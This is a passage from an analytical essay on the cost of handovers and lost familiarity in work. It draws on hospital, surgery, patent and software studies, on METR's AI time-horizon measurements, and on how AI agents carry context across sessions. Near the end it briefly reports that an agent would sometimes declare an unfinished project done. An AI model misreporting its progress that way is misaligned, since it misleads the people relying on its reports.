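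Aghayi and LaToza's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* compared microtasks with ordinary programming, which neither of the other two studies did. Its 28 developers worked on part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone, each on the same job, and the other half formed two groups of seven that shared the job through microtasks. The researchers checked the results against 39 things the finished program should do.

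| Average result | Working alone | Group of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Time until first line of code | 52 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Time until first completed task | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Length of first completed task | 51 lines | 7 lines |
| Required behaviours working at the end | 5.3 of 39 | 29.5 of 39 |
| Working behaviours per person | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Quality rating, out of five | 3.3 | 3.7 |

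Newcomers completed a first task almost four times as fast with microtasks, mainly because the task was much smaller. The time until they wrote their first line of code is a fairer comparison, and by that measure microtasks saved only 13 minutes. Some of that saving probably came from the tools, since the microtask groups had a ready-to-use programming environment, while people working alone had to download and build the project.

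In the groups, seven people accomplished 5.6 times as much as one person working alone, so each was about a fifth less productive. Brooks would probably have expected a greater loss. Only 54% of the code that group members first submitted remained at the end, but this did not noticeably harm quality. Four reviewers who did not know how each program had been written rated the groups' code slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant and there were only two groups.

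However, the researchers did not count the time they had spent dividing the work and writing detailed descriptions of what each part should do. In an industrial project that Aghayi and LaToza mention, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks on requirements and design before six workers built a web application in four weeks. Some of that preparation would have been necessary anyway, but it is the kind of planning that Cotra had in mind.

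Four hours is also too short to show the main benefit of working alone. The solo developers spent most of the session completing their first task. On a longer project, they would learn the code only once, whereas microtask workers must keep making sense of unfamiliar functions. Aghayi and LaToza point out that larger projects take newcomers longer to learn, which could make microtasks more attractive. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from this experiment which is larger.

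### When everyone can read everything

Everyone who worked on the Polymath Project could see the whole problem. In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether readers of his blog could solve a hard mathematical problem together in the comments. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, he was interested in problems that do not naturally split into many small tasks.

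Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns something like a one-player game of noughts and crosses in which the player tries not to make a line. If the board has enough dimensions, the player soon has to make one. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the proof used sophisticated tools, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one. He announced a solution within six weeks.

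Gowers credited the speed partly to public criticism. A mathematician may spend weeks on an approach that another expert can immediately see will fail. A Mosaic participant who saw only one subquestion could not have warned others that their approach to the whole problem would fail.

Polymath participants could also stay as long as they liked and become familiar with the problem. Six professional mathematicians did most of the work, and the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. The amount of reading may have discouraged latecomers from joining, although many readers probably also lacked the necessary skill. Polymath therefore shows that people can work together on a problem that is hard to divide, but not that they can replace one another.

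### What a longer shift would have fixed

Goldhaber later said that the relay had not been particularly informative about the larger question, because the groups had found the puzzles hard and he could not tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame. Ought had noted at the time that some players could not have solved the puzzles even on their own. Those players' failures don't show whether anything was lost in the handovers.

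More time would probably have helped with other failures. Someone with an hour could have read the ten-page document and still had 50 minutes to work. They might well have found the faulty line that 41 players missed. These relays give little reason to think the puzzles were unsuitable for handovers.

A longer shift does not help if the rules of the experiment, or a bad division of the work, keep necessary information from the worker. A judge who saw only the words "kids" and "brats" could not have learned from them that the activists were adults, even with all day to study them. That judge needed to see more of the review. Similarly, the people who had to write tests for a wrongly described function needed a way to correct the description.

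The relay's low success rate is a poor guide to what would happen if people handed over a long project every two weeks, because catch-up time doesn't shrink in proportion to the task. A ten-minute shift is a ninth of a 90-minute puzzle, equivalent to about 11 days of Alice's hundred-day task. But even a small puzzle takes a few minutes to read and understand, which is a large share of a ten-minute shift.

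A better experiment would give similar teams the same problems with shifts of different lengths, and compare the teams with people working alone. Shlegeris asked how the slowdown would change with the length of the shift, but none of these studies measured that. Apart from the Polymath mathematicians, no participant spent more than about five hours on one project, so even those who worked alone were new to their projects when they stopped.

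## What familiarity is worth in ordinary work

Researchers have used the records of hospitals, software companies and patent offices to find out how much an employer loses when an experienced worker leaves. These records cover people who worked together for years or moved between workplaces. However, hardly anyone in these studies changed colleagues or workplaces at random, so most of the results have more than one possible explanation.

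### Handing over patients

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift. Longer shifts would mean fewer handovers, but tired doctors make more mistakes, so hospitals have cut trainee doctors' hours and accepted more handovers. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested whether a standard procedure could make these handovers safer on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada.

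The procedure, I-PASS, has five steps. The departing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists the jobs still to do, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points. The trainees learned the procedure in a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play. Senior doctors also watched them use it and gave feedback.

Researchers checked 10,740 admissions for errors in the six months before I-PASS was introduced and the six months after. The error rate fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. The spoken handover took hardly any longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

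All nine hospitals adopted the procedure, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the improvement. The nurses who searched for errors also knew whether I-PASS was in use, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. Harm that no doctor could have prevented stayed about the same, though, so the patients had probably not just become easier to treat. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six.

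Errors in diagnosis fell by about a third. Medication errors, which had made up half of the total, fell so little that the drop could have been chance. This makes sense, because a doctor can miscalculate a dose even after a good briefing.

If I-PASS caused the whole improvement, poor handovers had contributed to at least 23% of the errors. The share could be higher, since even a good handover may lose some of what the first doctor knew. Nobody can measure how many errors would remain if one tireless doctor looked after each patient throughout.

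Later studies suggest that improving the notes is easier than improving patients' health. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 handovers. After 18 months, eight of the nine features they checked had improved, but readmissions and several complications had not changed significantly. Complications such as urinary infections may have little to do with handovers, or the study may have included too few patients to detect a difference. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* also reports improvements in every part of the handover in Sudan, where hospitals are short of supplies and reliable data.

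Doctors do not always keep following the I-PASS handoff procedure. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the procedure's main limitation, and cites a study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Much of the evidence comes from trainees, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats it as an open question whether more experienced doctors would keep using the procedure.

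Hospital wards are well suited to this kind of procedure. The children in the study by Starmer and colleagues stayed for about five days on average, and much of what the next doctor needed to know would fit on a standard form. If Alice has spent eight months on a research project, she has far more to explain to Bob, and no standard form exists for it.

### Surgeons away from their usual hospital

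Surgeons who operate at a second hospital bring their skill with them but work with different nurses, anaesthetists and equipment. Huckman and Pisano used this to find out how much a surgeon's performance depends on the hospital. Their 2003 paper, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, is an early version of their 2006 article, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*.

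The study covered more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average three-month period, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. Because these surgeons worked at different hospitals at roughly the same time, a difference in a surgeon's results between two hospitals could not be due to one set of operations coming later in the surgeon's career.

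Huckman and Pisano compared death rates after adjusting for how ill the patients were. If a surgeon had done about 18 more operations at the same hospital in the previous three months, a patient's risk of dying was about 0.34 percentage points lower. The typical risk was 1.8%. Extra operations at other hospitals made no measurable difference.

One possible explanation is that surgeons learn how a particular team and hospital work; another is that a hospital gives its best nurses and anaesthetists to the surgeons who bring in the most patients. To test the second explanation, the researchers adjusted for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. Recent experience at the same hospital still predicted fewer deaths, but its advantage over experience elsewhere was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for familiarity is weaker than the headline result suggests.

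The researchers also estimated what would happen if surgeons who divided their time moved all their operations to their main hospital. For a surgeon with a 60/40 split, the death rate would fall from 3% to about 2.7%. Across the state, there would be about 12 fewer deaths a year out of 598. This assumes that surgeons and hospitals were otherwise equally good, but it suggests that the loss from dividing time between hospitals is modest.

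Bypass operations are too short to count as long-horizon tasks. The surgeons became familiar with a hospital by repeating similar operations there, so their results show that even short tasks can depend on context a newcomer lacks. Someone who joins a long project at an unfamiliar company has to learn about both the project and the company.

### Teams that have worked together before

Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) measured familiarity between colleagues more directly in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, a study of an Indian software services firm where teams often changed members between projects. For each team, they calculated how often its members had worked together before.

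*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) reports on 1,004 projects involving 11,376 employees at Wipro. When team familiarity was 50% higher, the software had 19% fewer defects and the project's spending deviated 30% less from its budget. Years at the firm did not consistently predict performance, though years in the same role did. An employer who replaces one veteran with another may therefore lose team familiarity, which neither person's CV would show.

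The same article describes a study of audit and consulting teams, in which clients rated the performance of highly familiar teams 10% better. But managers may keep a team together because it already works well, or give it a type of project it has done before. Either would make familiarity look more valuable than it is.

Where people become familiar with one another also seems to matter. *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, a study of three years of projects at a large Indian software firm, reports that working together in one location helped later performance significantly more than working together at a distance. Colleagues in one place may learn things about one another that they would not learn from messages and shared files.

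Familiarity may even outweigh tiredness. Huckman and Staats mention a NASA study in which tired flight crews who knew one another made about half as many errors as rested crews who did not. They also report that 73% of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day of flying together. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all flights take place on a crew's first day together.

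Researchers caution that most studies of familiarity concern fairly routine work, such as surgery, auditing and flying. In creative work, a newcomer's ideas might matter more than familiarity, and teams that stay together too long can run short of new ones. A study of professional basketball found that teams made fewer bad passes as their players became more familiar with one another, but only up to a point. Beyond that point errors rose, perhaps because opponents could predict the team's moves.

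### When a collaborator dies

Inventors do more original work, and their patents record who worked with whom. But two inventors may stop working together because their partnership was already failing. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) avoids much of this problem by studying what happened to American inventors after a co-inventor died at 60 or younger.

One study matched 4,714 deceased inventors with living inventors of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared the co-inventors of the two groups. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned about 4% less than the comparison group, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15% lower.

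Inventors at the same firm who had never patented with the dead person did not suffer a similar decline, and the average effect did not depend on the deceased being a star. These findings count against two other explanations, the loss of a brilliant colleague and the interruption of a project. The decline was greater when the two inventors had worked together closely, and it seemed to come from losing something they had built up over several projects rather than from having suited each other from the start. If so, an employer could not immediately restore what was lost by hiring an equally talented replacement.

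Much of the decline was in patents that the two inventors would have produced together. When the researchers left out patents shared with the deceased, the effect was much smaller, though the survivors' other work also declined. The 15% figure therefore measures how much a survivor's patenting falls after losing a partner, not how well another person could finish the dead inventor's projects.

In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany. The surviving collaborators again produced somewhat less on average, but there was no loss among those who had worked for the same employer as the deceased. These collaborators were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

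Poege and colleagues argue that an employer who has lost one inventor needs the remaining ones more, and so offers them better conditions and more resources. If so, the knowledge is still lost, but the employer compensates for it. Close colleagues may also have already known enough to continue the work. These explanations are hard to distinguish using patent counts, and a company whose output does not fall after a death may still bear the loss in some other way.

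Bankruptcy can break up a whole team at once. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that after a bankruptcy, American inventors who depended on teams produced fewer and less influential patents. But inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. The best teams may have been the most likely to find jobs together, which would explain part of the gain. Still, the finding suggests inventors can cope with a new workplace if they keep their colleagues, whereas the data on surgeons could not separate the effect of colleagues from that of the workplace.

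### Programs that lose their makers

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program can suffer badly from losing its makers, even if all the code survives. He thought that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents express only part of this understanding. He called it a theory, meaning the ability to do something intelligently and also to explain it and answer questions about it.

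A programmer who has what Naur called the theory of a program can say which features of the world the program reflects, why each part is the way it is, and how best to change it. Naur thought that how best to change a program was especially hard to write down. To make a good change, a programmer has to notice that the new requirement resembles something the program already does, and he argued that no set of rules could fully capture such resemblances.

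One of Naur's examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the original group. Yet in several cases they overlooked what the compiler could already do and proposed patches that would have spoiled its structure. The original programmers spotted these problems at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without that guidance, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but that haphazard additions had made it useless.

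He concluded from this that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if people continue to use it. He thought a new team could not revive the theory from documents alone, and might do better to discard the code and solve the problem again from scratch. In the earlier cost model, he was claiming that no amount of catch-up time is enough if Bob has only Alice's documents. He recommended that newcomers work closely with people who already understand the program.

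Naur's evidence came from a few cases he knew, and in the compiler example the second group may simply have been less skilled. His conclusion also seems too strong as a general rule, because some programs survive the loss of their makers. In *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that 315 had lost their main developers, and that 128 of those (41%) survived because new developers took over.

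Many of the new developers took part because they used the software themselves, so they already had some familiarity with it. The main obstacles they named were a lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the official code. This suggests that understanding the program was not always the hardest part, although the survey would have missed people who tried to understand a program and gave up. A project also counted as surviving if new people kept developing it, even if they made it worse, as happened in Naur's example. The 41% is therefore compatible with a milder version of his argument, in which newcomers can rebuild enough understanding to continue but may lose much of the original design.

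### What goes missing, and what records can save

Some losses happen because nobody wrote down a fact the next worker needed. Better records can prevent most of these, and I-PASS suggests they need not take much longer to produce. Part of I-PASS's value may come from steps that ordinary notes tend to omit. Writing down what might go wrong makes the departing worker think ahead, and asking the newcomer to repeat the main points reveals misunderstandings while the departing worker is still there to correct them.

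Records could also preserve much of what a worker knows about failed attempts. But the relay players who spent their whole turn reading a bare list of failures found that it was not enough. Bob needs to know why each attempt failed and whether the reason still applies. For example, if Alice rejected a material because it was too expensive, he should reconsider it when the price falls.

Judgement is harder to record when it comes from months of making decisions and seeing the results. Alice may be able to list the warning signs she looks for, but not how strong they must be before she acts. Worked examples could help Bob learn faster, but he would still need practice, preferably with someone who can tell him when he is wrong. Naur's compiler group had the documents and some advice, but had not spent enough time making changes under the original programmers' guidance.

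Relationships and trust are the hardest to pass on in writing, though records can replace a small part of them. Huckman and Staats suggest that familiar teams do better partly because their members know who knows what, and a newcomer could learn that from a good directory. But a directory can't make people willing to admit mistakes to a colleague they have just met. For that, the employer has to keep people together or give them time to get to know one another.

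None of these studies shows how much of the loss came from each cause. The 23% fall in medical errors is the best estimate of how much of that loss a better handover can prevent, but it comes from short hospital stays, where missing facts were probably a large part of the problem. It would be risky to expect the same benefit on a project that depends mainly on judgement or trust.

The causes suggest how Alice should use her last two weeks if she resigns. She can write down the facts and the failed attempts on her own. Her time with Bob is better spent watching him make the decisions, since he can't get that supervised practice from her notes after she leaves.

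## How tests of AI treat context

METR designs its time horizons to leave out nearly all the familiarity that surgeons, inventors and programmers build up in ordinary work. It gives people and AI agents tasks that neither has seen before, along with the information they need. Its hours therefore measure how long a task would take a new contractor rather than Alice.

### Timing newcomers

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take seconds. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

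The people METR hires get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For the 2025 paper, they spent 2,529 hours on over 800 attempts. METR ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead.

METR scores the agents' work with computer programs, so it can run an agent on every task several times. Automatic scoring requires METR to specify in advance exactly what counts as success. Employers rarely specify a job that completely, because a colleague who has been there for a year already knows most of what they want.

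The S-shaped curve that METR fits to the results has this formula:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here h is the agent's horizon, t is the time people took, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. If t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the agent has a 50% chance of success. Context enters the formula only through t. If METR had timed people who knew the projects well, t would have been smaller wherever familiarity helps, and the same successes would have given the agent a shorter horizon.

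One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, listed other choices that affect the estimates of how long tasks take. Using an ordinary average would have raised the estimates by about 25%. Counting a failed attempt as evidence that a task takes longer would also have raised them, whereas top engineers would have been faster than the people METR hired. Such choices hardly affect the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But they affect what a two-hour horizon means, and context probably affects it more than any of them.

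### Contractors and maintainers

To see how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues used five issues (requests to fix or add something) from METR's own code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the maintainers who look after the code. The AI agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times.

By this factor, a two-hour horizon corresponds to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. The agents' results support METR's advice to read its hours as a newcomer's hours. However, five issues from one organisation cannot establish the factor precisely, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers than the contractors, or have thought about some of the issues before the timing began.

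How fast AI appears to improve can also depend on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real repairs to open-source programs, and their estimated lengths are meant to reflect the time an experienced maintainer would need. On these repairs, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may fall furthest below a contractor's time on the easier repairs. If so, early models that could do only easy repairs would have horizons that are much too short, and later progress would look faster than it was.

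### Does the gap shrink on longer tasks?

One forecaster applied the factor of 5 to 18 to METR's trend, also required agents to succeed 80% of the time, and concluded that the forecast should be over three years later. In a reconstruction of the arithmetic, dividing a horizon by 5 to 18 sets it back by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. Requiring 80% success shortens it by another factor of four to six, which adds 2 to 2.6 doublings. At the original rate of seven months per doubling, the total delay is 30 to 47 months.

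A reply argued that the factor would not carry over to long tasks, because the maintainers had spent months learning the code and then applied that knowledge to jobs of perhaps ten minutes to an hour. If a task takes an experienced worker a month, someone without context might need two months, or six in an especially tricky field, but not 5 to 18 months. The writer guessed that having the context would make adding an optimisation to a compiler two to four times faster, and would save almost no time on some tasks.

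Suppose a newcomer needs c hours to catch up on a task that takes an experienced worker t hours. The newcomer then takes 1 + c/t times as long. If a newcomer takes ten times as long on a half-hour job, catching up takes four and a half hours, which would add less than 3% to a month-long task of 167 working hours. But the ratio shrinks on longer tasks only if c grows more slowly than t, and someone making a month-long change to a compiler has to understand more of it than someone making a half-hour repair. The guess in the reply that a newcomer would need two months for a one-month task implies a month of catching up.

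The forecaster agreed that the gap should narrow, and noted that this could mean recent progress is more impressive than it looks. Suppose newcomers take 10 minutes on one task and 20 on another, including eight minutes on each to get oriented. An experienced worker would need two minutes for the first and 12 for the second. An agent that progressed from doing the first task to doing the second would have doubled its horizon measured in newcomers' time, but increased it sixfold measured in experienced workers' time.

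The forecaster also described a less favourable possibility. People may learn too little about a project in an hour to speed up, which would have made them easier for agents to compete with on short tasks. On longer tasks, people would get faster as they learned the project. Timing people and agents on tasks of many lengths would help to decide between these possibilities, but METR's five issues are too few for this.

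Samuel Albanie, a machine learning researcher, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same comparison. He put the gap at about tenfold and attributed most of it to onboarding, the period in which new staff learn about a project from its code, its records and their colleagues. METR's agents did not get the team's chat threads, emails, plans or related issues, although a model can read these far faster than a person. Albanie expected employers to overcome the obstacles to giving agents this material, mainly awkward formats and security risks. He thought agents would then gain at least most of the benefit people get from onboarding. Because many valuable long tasks depend on context, he predicted that horizons would soon rise well above METR's trend.

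He also set up a prediction market on the next doubling, which resolved "yes" after METR tested OpenAI's o3 model. The result only weakly supports his reasoning, because METR's standard tasks are self-contained and an agent would gain little from onboarding. His argument also assumes that most of what maintainers know is written down. Naur thought the most important part was not written down. If he was right, an agent that had read every email could still choose the wrong way to change a program.

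### Experienced developers on their own projects

In a randomised trial published in July 2025, METR tested AI tools with developers who already had the context. The 16 developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to save 24% of their time and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20%.

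These tools are now long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of what AI can do for developers today. It is still relevant because METR counted the developers' familiarity with their code among the likely reasons for the slowdown. Someone who knows where a change belongs gains little from a tool that can find the place, and may lose time correcting code that breaks the project's unwritten rules. A contractor new to the same projects might well have saved time.

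The result seemed to conflict with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour. In August 2025, METR tried to reconcile the two by having an agent based on that model attempt 18 of the trial's tasks on its own. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers read the code and found none of it ready to use. It often lacked documentation or tests, or was of poor quality. METR estimated that even the code that passed would need 20 to 30 minutes of a person's work on average.

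METR now cites this drop in performance under human review as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The finding also shows a limit of taking test tasks from real projects. A scoring program that checks only whether the code works does not test for the project's other standards, which are part of the context a maintainer has absorbed.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that its data had become unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so AI probably helped less on the tasks that remained. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true saving was probably larger. The change from the first trial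 does not show that familiarity had stopped mattering, because the tools had improved so much in between.

### One person's time and a team's time

Longer horizons are also harder to interpret. The January essay for METR notes that every task in METR's collection is self-contained, whereas most months-long tasks require collaboration. It says a three-year horizon could mean that the AI can replace a person for three years with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all. METR had no tasks in which an agent and a person exchange messages over many turns, so its data could not support one meaning over the other.

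Very long tasks are also impractical to time. METR can pay someone to work on a test for eight hours, but not realistically for three years, so it has to estimate how long such tasks take. Most of its longer tasks already lacked human timings in January 2026, and one of the author's colleagues had pointed out that systematic errors in the estimates could distort the acceleration METR measured in 2025.

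The proposal by Cotra's colleague to use a large team's time instead would matter most for such tasks. If longer work is easier to divide, as Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence, a team could finish a project of several person-years in a tenth of the calendar time one person would need, or less.

Team time has a weakness too, because it can give the same rating to two very different projects. Ten people might finish one project in a month by talking constantly, and another in a month by each working on a separate piece. An employer could give the pieces of the second project to ten contractors who never meet, but the first would need a team that works together.

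### The decomposed time horizon

In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that public AI models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He gave this estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering).

A commenter thought that "months" or "years" might be the wrong way to describe a task if an AI system can spend a great deal of labour on it. The commenter suggested that forecasters instead imagine an unlimited supply of people, each of whom works on the task for only T hours, and ask how small T can be if they are still to finish it. The smallest such T is the task's decomposed time horizon.

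The commenter's example was rewriting an existing program with a full set of tests. A newcomer can pick a test that the new program fails, look up how the original behaves, write the missing piece, and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. If each person can make progress in a few days, the decomposed horizon is a few days, even if one person would need a year for the whole program. The commenter expected such a team to write hard-to-maintain code and make many mistakes that the tests did not cover, and saw roughly the same failures in AI systems' work.

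Greenblatt broadly agreed, but said he had meant AI budgets of between 1% and 100% of what people would cost, not unlimited spending. By his definition, an AI has a one-week decomposed horizon if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each leave after a week, with total labour capped at about 100 times what the task would normally need.

Without a cap, the measure fails for any task whose result is quick to check, because with enough newcomers somebody would succeed by chance, even at typing the right program. If the dials on Simon's ten-dial lock did not click, for example, each newcomer could try one combination and leave, and eventually somebody would open it. T would then be a few seconds, although the job would take an enormous number of attempts. A cap rules out such solutions but still allows a lot of rereading and failed attempts.

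A hundred times the normal labour is more than any employer would pay for, but the exact cap may not matter much. In the earlier cost model, a worker spends c hours catching up and w hours writing notes. To keep total labour within k times the normal amount, each shift must last at least:

(c + w) × k / (k − 1)

If catching up and writing notes take a total of six hours per shift, the shortest possible shift is 12 hours when total labour is capped at twice the normal amount, 6.7 hours when the cap is ten times, and 6.06 hours when it is a hundred times. Under a generous cap, the decomposed horizon is therefore almost equal to the time lost at each handover, however long the whole task is. The task's length matters again if catch-up time grows as the work proceeds.

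The cap also limits labour but not elapsed time. If only one person can work on a one-year task at a time, using a hundred times the labour would take a century. AI agents work faster than people, so they would finish sooner, but anyone using this measure for a real project would also need to set a deadline.

Greenblatt doubted how far a comparison with teams of people could go. AI agents may soon be better than people at leaving notes for their successors and picking up a project from written records, so they might succeed where a team working the same shifts would fail. He also found it hard to translate the measure into practical effects, since an AI with a one-week decomposed horizon could be far more useful than one with an ordinary one-week horizon. As an alternative, he suggested keeping the original measure and reporting it separately for different kinds of task.

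### One project, three measures

Suppose a company wants a new payroll program that would take one capable person 2,000 hours, or about a year. Planning takes 160 hours, each of ten modules takes another 160, and fitting the modules together takes 240. (These numbers are invented.)

By METR's measure, this is a 2,000-hour task. A team could finish it in 15 weeks, or 600 working hours, but the company would pay for 2,400 hours of labour. One person plans for four weeks, ten people then each spend a week learning the plan and four weeks building a module, and one person spends six weeks fitting the modules together.

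To find the decomposed horizon, suppose a newcomer to a module spends eight hours in total catching up and writing notes. For planning and fitting, a newcomer spends 34 hours, because they have to understand the whole program. If labour is capped at 100 times the normal amount, people could build the modules in shifts of just over eight hours, but planning and fitting would need shifts of just over 34. The project's decomposed horizon is therefore just over 34 hours, because all the jobs have to get done. With 40-hour shifts, labour would be far below the cap, at about 4,670 hours, or 2.3 times what one person would need.

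In one variation of the project, the company has the old program to copy and a full set of tests, so each handover takes only eight hours. In the other, every part of the program affects every other part, so people cannot work on it at the same time. Writing notes then takes two hours, and catching up takes four hours plus 0.1 hours for each hour of progress already made.

| Project | One person's time | Team's time | Decomposed horizon |
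|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 2,000 hours | 600 hours | about 34 hours |
| Old program and full tests available | 2,000 hours | 600 hours | about 8 hours |
| Every part affects every other | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | about 206 hours |

The three projects are equally long by METR's measure, and the first two also have the same team time. But newcomers could finish one project in day-long shifts, while another needs people who stay for more than five weeks. In the original version, only a fifth of the work needs long shifts. If one employee stayed to do the planning and the fitting, newcomers could do the rest in shifts of little more than a day.

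### Measurement in late 2026

On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and introduced its warning about longer values. The estimates had already been getting less certain. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, METR's central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January essay for METR, the uncertainty came from a shortage of tasks longer than about two hours.

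A horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger collection in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The same number of doublings can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are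 tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the trend to months assume that the relation between task length and difficulty stays regular in a range where METR has hardly any tasks.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

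The longer tasks address the shortage that prompted the May warning. The failed evaluations are harder to interpret, because METR's staff know which evaluations the organisation already has and what it still needs to find out. The models may have lacked that context rather than judgement. Comparing them with a skilled outsider given the same brief would help show which was missing.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that even a good benchmark gives a misleading picture of ordinary work. Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than in tests and AI completes much shorter tasks. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. In March, Redwood Research had estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks at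 AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, with no sign that the gap was growing quickly. Naam thinks the gap is now widening every month.

Missing context could explain part of this gap, but so could vague goals and results that are slow or expensive to check. A test could help separate these explanations by giving the same agent the same internal tasks twice, first with only the written request and then with the team's messages, plans and earlier decisions added. If Albanie is right, the agent should do much better with the extra material, but it would make little difference if most of what the staff know was never written down.

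## How AI agents carry context, and whether they can build familiarity

A language model can hold knowledge in two places. Training puts general knowledge into its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, and these normally stay fixed once the developer has released the model. Information about a particular project has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The window fills up as an agent works, because every file it opens, command it runs and error message it receives adds text. When there is no room left, the agent has to continue from a summary or start a new session with only notes and files, so a long AI project is a series of handovers even if the same model does all the work.

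Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a guide from November 2025, compares a long-running agent's work to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A harness is the program that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and controls what text it receives. With a simple harness, even Claude Opus 4.5 could not build a good application from a one-line request, such as to copy Anthropic's chatbot website.

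The agent tended to attempt everything at once and fill its context window in the middle of a feature. The next session then found half-finished code with no explanation and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the program to work again. Later in a project, a new session would sometimes see that a lot already existed and declare the job finished.

### One session, step by step

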